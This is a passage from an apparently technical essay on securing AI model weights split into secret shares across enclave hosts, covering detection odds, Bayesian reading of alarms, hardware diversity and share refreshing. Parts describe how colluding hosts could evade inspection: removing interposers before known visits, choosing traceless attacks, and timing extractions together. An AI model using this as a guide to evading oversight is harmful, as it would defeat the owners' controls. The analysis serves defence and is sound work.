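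Hosts with the same hardware can use the same attack, and if it leaves no trace on one machine, it probably leaves none on the others. Separate inspectors can still help if the attack does leave a trace, because one may notice what another misses. In that case the formula becomes *q*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*), which can never exceed *q*. If the inspectors also make the same mistakes, for example because they all follow one flawed checklist, inspecting more hosts adds nothing:

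| Hosts that extract a share | All outcomes independent | Same attack, independent inspections | Identical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |

The value of *d* depends on whether the inspector opens the right server, recognises the interposer and arrives while it is still in place. Suppose a share takes up six servers, the host fits an interposer to one of them, and the inspector has time to open two. The inspector then has a one-in-three chance of opening the right server. An inspector who recognises an interposer nine times out of ten would find it 30% of the time, and the chance of catching at least one of two hosts would fall from 51% to 28%. If the host knows the date of the visit, it can remove the interposer beforehand, and *d* may be close to zero.

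The host also has some control over *q*, because it chooses the attack. A careful host will pick a software attack that leaves almost no trace, so an average over all known attacks would be misleading. If every host can do this, *q* is close to zero and better inspections barely help. If only one of three hosts can, the owner still has a 51% chance of catching one of the other two.

The inspector also has to find the trace before the hosts pool their shares. If two hosts extract their shares on the same night, finding a trace the following week is too late. But if host A extracts its share in March and host B in June, an inspection of A in April has a 30% chance of warning the owner before the hosts have both shares. Frequent inspections therefore help more if something prevents the hosts from extracting their shares at the same time, but the hardware doesn't prevent this.

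### What an alarm or a clean inspection shows

The formula gives the chance of an alarm if the hosts are guilty, but the owner needs to know the chance that a host is guilty if there is an alarm. That also depends on how common extraction is and how often honest hosts cause alarms.

For another illustration, suppose that 1% of hosts extract their share in a given year. Seals, logs and key-release records together raise an alarm for 60% of those hosts, which is more optimistic than the 30% used above. They also raise one for 2% of honest hosts, because of repairs, flat batteries and similar causes. Among 10,000 hosts:

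- 100 extract their share, and 60 of them cause an alarm.
- 9,900 are honest, and 198 of them cause an alarm anyway.

Of the 258 alarms, 60 are genuine and 198 involve honest hosts, so an alarm raises the probability that a host has extracted its share from 1% to about 23%. Of the 9,742 hosts with no alarm, 40 have extracted their share, so the absence of an alarm lowers that probability from 1% to about 0.4%.

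This is Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability when new evidence arrives. If *E* means that the host extracted its share and *A* means that there was an alarm, then

P(*E* | *A*) = P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*A* | no *E*) P(no *E*)].

With these inputs, it is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0198), or 23%. Different assumptions change the result a great deal:

| Hosts that extract | Alarm if guilty | Alarm if honest | Probability of extraction after an alarm | After silence |
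|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% |

Reducing false alarms is the most effective way to make an alarm convincing. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the probability of theft after an alarm from 23% to 86%, even with no change in the detection rate. This is a good reason to have a witness at each repair and to record temperature and power supply independently.

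It does almost nothing to make the absence of alarms more convincing, since that is good evidence only if most extractions cause alarms. If only 5% do, a year without alarms barely changes the probability that an extraction has occurred. Repeating inspections doesn't help with extractions that leave no trace. If half leave none, even perfect daily inspections will miss that half, so a clean record can lower the probability from 1% only to about 0.5%.

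The share of dishonest hosts is the least certain input. The owner has no record of past cases, and ICANN's 5% is also an assumption. An owner who starts out trusting a host will still mostly trust it after one alarm, while a more suspicious owner will see the same alarm as strong evidence. A contract could avoid this argument by specifying what happens after each kind of alarm.

### Opening, copying and pooling

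The probabilities so far are for extraction, but many traces don't prove that a share was extracted. A torn seal or an interposer shows that someone reached the hardware, not that they obtained the share. The attack may have failed, or the seal may have torn when a technician opened the server to replace a fan.

Evidence of copying has to involve the share or its key. An unexplained key release is better evidence than a torn seal, because the host already has the file that the key opens. Even with the key, no one can learn anything about the weights from one share alone.

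To prove that hosts pooled their shares, the owner has to show that enough of them worked together to reach the threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that hosts A and B are colluding and have both extracted their shares, and that otherwise both are honest. Suppose also that each host has the same 60% chance of an alarm if it is guilty and 2% if it is honest, and that, given whether the hosts are guilty, the result at one doesn't affect the result at the other. An alarm at A raises the probability of collusion from 1% to 23%. If an inspector then finds nothing at B, the probability falls to 11%. If there is an alarm at B too, it rises to 90%.

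The second host is therefore the best place to look after an alarm at the first. But a second alarm adds much evidence only if the same innocent event is unlikely to have caused both. If A and B are in the same city and one power cut restarted both, the second restart adds very little.

Even 90% isn't direct proof of pooling, because the hosts could have copied their shares without combining them. For direct proof, the owner would need to find the weights on another machine or have a participant come forward. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a colluder can publish a cryptographic proof against the others, including cases where the colluders use an automatic contract to punish anyone who talks. No such system is unconditionally secure against colluders who use these contracts, even if the whistleblower stays anonymous and can identify everyone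 involved. The paper's protocol requires a small deposit and can still work when the colluders' contract uses a deposit roughly *t* times larger. The protocol could complement hardware evidence, which can show that a host extracted its share but usually not what the host did next.

The owner can act before it has proof of pooling. IANA requires its staff to treat a new root key as compromised if they lose track of a backup device while transporting it, even without evidence of copying. A similar rule would suit weight shares. A 23% chance of extraction is too low to justify accusing a host of theft, but it is a good reason to replace the shares and inspect the other hosts.

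### Hardware from different makers

Giving each host a different kind of enclave, as Signal's key-recovery system does, can improve the odds. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes splitting each user's secret among three types of enclave at three cloud companies: Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google, and Nitro at Amazon. An attacker who breaks two of them learns nothing about the secret. When the developers published the design, they had already deployed part of it to millions of users.

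Connell and colleagues considered using independent organisations instead of different hardware, but concluded that reliable and trustworthy ones are difficult and expensive to find. The owner of weight shares needs both, because different hardware does not help if one company runs all of it.

Using hardware from different makers also strengthens the argument that Eichner and colleagues make for enclaves. When the host is the suspect, that argument depends entirely on the hardware being as secure as its maker claims. With two makers, colluding hosts have to break both makers' protections.

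Using a different product for each share can prevent more thefts than it detects. Suppose, for illustration, that hosts have a 10% chance of finding a working attack on any one product. If two hosts use the same product, they have a 10% chance of being able to extract both shares. If they use different products with unrelated flaws, the chance falls to 1%, and with three hosts on three such products, the chance of extracting all three shares is 0.1%. Different attacks also leave different traces, which moves the chance of detection towards the independent column in the earlier table.

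However, flaws in different types of enclave may be related. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that spreads shares over Intel's SGX and TDX enclaves and CSV, an enclave from the Chinese company Hygon. Their security argument assumes that flaws in different types of enclave are uncorrelated. But DDRop affects both of the Intel types, and TEE.fail works against both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. If there is a 5% chance of an attack that works on every maker's enclaves, using more makers can't reduce the chance of a successful theft below 5%.

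The number of hosts with each product matters too. One group in Xu and colleagues' speed tests had one machine with SGX, one with CSV and two with TDX. In a group of four, any two shares reveal the secret, so a single flaw in TDX would have been enough to expose it. Their design limits the number of machines of each type. For weight shares, the owner should set this limit below the number of shares needed to rebuild the model.

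Sometimes there are few makers to choose from. The HSMs for the root key and for Verisign's daily key both came to include Thales devices. Verisign's previous supplier had announced that it would stop supporting its product. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) cites a study that stressed the importance of HSM diversity, but also notes that devices certified under older standards are becoming scarce. A weight owner would face a similar problem with GPUs. It could use Intel processors at one host and AMD processors at another, but if both hosts use NVIDIA GPUs, a flaw in the GPUs' protection could expose both shares.

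### Refreshing the shares

Mixed hardware doesn't protect against a patient attacker, who can break one type of enclave this year and another next year. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the shares regularly, not only after a flaw becomes known.

Two hosts can do this with a shared seed. Take the earlier shares of 201 and 60 again, for a weight of 5. The owner sends both enclaves the same 32-byte seed, encrypted so that the hosts can't read it. Each enclave expands the seed into a long list of random-looking numbers, one for each weight. Suppose the number for this weight is 100. Enclave A adds it and enclave B subtracts it:

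| | Host A | Host B | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201 | 60 | 5 |
| February | 201 + 100 = 301, wraps to 45 | 60 − 100 = −40, wraps to 216 | 5 |
| A's January copy with B's February copy | 201 | 216 | 161 |
| A's February copy with B's January copy | 45 | 60 | 105 |

The two changes cancel out, so the model still works. But someone who copied A's share in January and B's in February gets 161, and can't learn anything about the weight from that unless they also know the 100.

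The enclaves must therefore delete the seed right after using it. If B's enclave still has the seed when an attacker breaks into it in February, the attacker can add 100 to B's new share to recover the old share, 60, and combine it with A's January copy. Generating each month's seed from a permanent master seed would be worse, because anyone who stole the master seed could undo every refresh. The old wrapping keys must also be deleted, as with any replacement of shares.

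Hosts that use Beaver triples also need to refresh their shares of the random mask *a*. They all know the masked weight *d*, which is the weight minus *a*, so someone who collects all the shares of *a* can add *d* and recover the weight (7 − 2 = 5 in the earlier example). Refreshing only the weight's shares would not prevent this.

A shared seed makes the refresh practical for large models, because the owner sends each host 32 bytes instead of 8 TB and the enclaves need only one addition or subtraction per weight. Xu and colleagues' system is more general. It lets machines join or leave and tolerates some misbehaving during the process, but it is much slower. With four TDX machines, it took about 2.4 seconds to reissue the shares of 1,000 stored items. If each item was 1 KB, as in the paper's other speed tests, an 8 TB share would take about seven months at that rate.

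**Refreshing the shares doesn't help if an attacker copies both in the same period.** The February copies, 45 and 216, still combine to give 5, however often the shares change later. Signal users can replace the secret itself, but a weight owner has no equivalent option, because the old weights would still run even if the owner trained a new model.

Refreshing therefore protects much better against separate thefts than against collusion. Suppose an outsider breaks into each of two hosts once during a year, in random months. With monthly refreshes, the chance that both thefts fall in the same month is 1 in 12, or about 8%. For three hosts it is 1 in 144. Two colluding hosts can agree on a date, which makes their chance of getting matching shares close to 100%.

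Connell and colleagues assume that makers patch many flaws quickly, which makes it hard for an attacker to have working attacks on several types of enclave in the same period. That is reasonable for software flaws, but makers don't plan to fix some memory-bus attacks, so hosts can keep using them. The hosts can prepare an interposer at each site, wait until all of them work, and copy every share in the same afternoon.

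The owner gains some evidence by forcing colluding hosts to act together. With monthly refreshes, they have to extract matching shares within the same month, so any traces should appear close together. If 2% of honest hosts have an unexplained restart in a given month and the causes are unrelated, two particular honest hosts will both have one about once in 2,500 months. An owner that sees one such restart should refresh the shares immediately, before the other host can copy a matching share.
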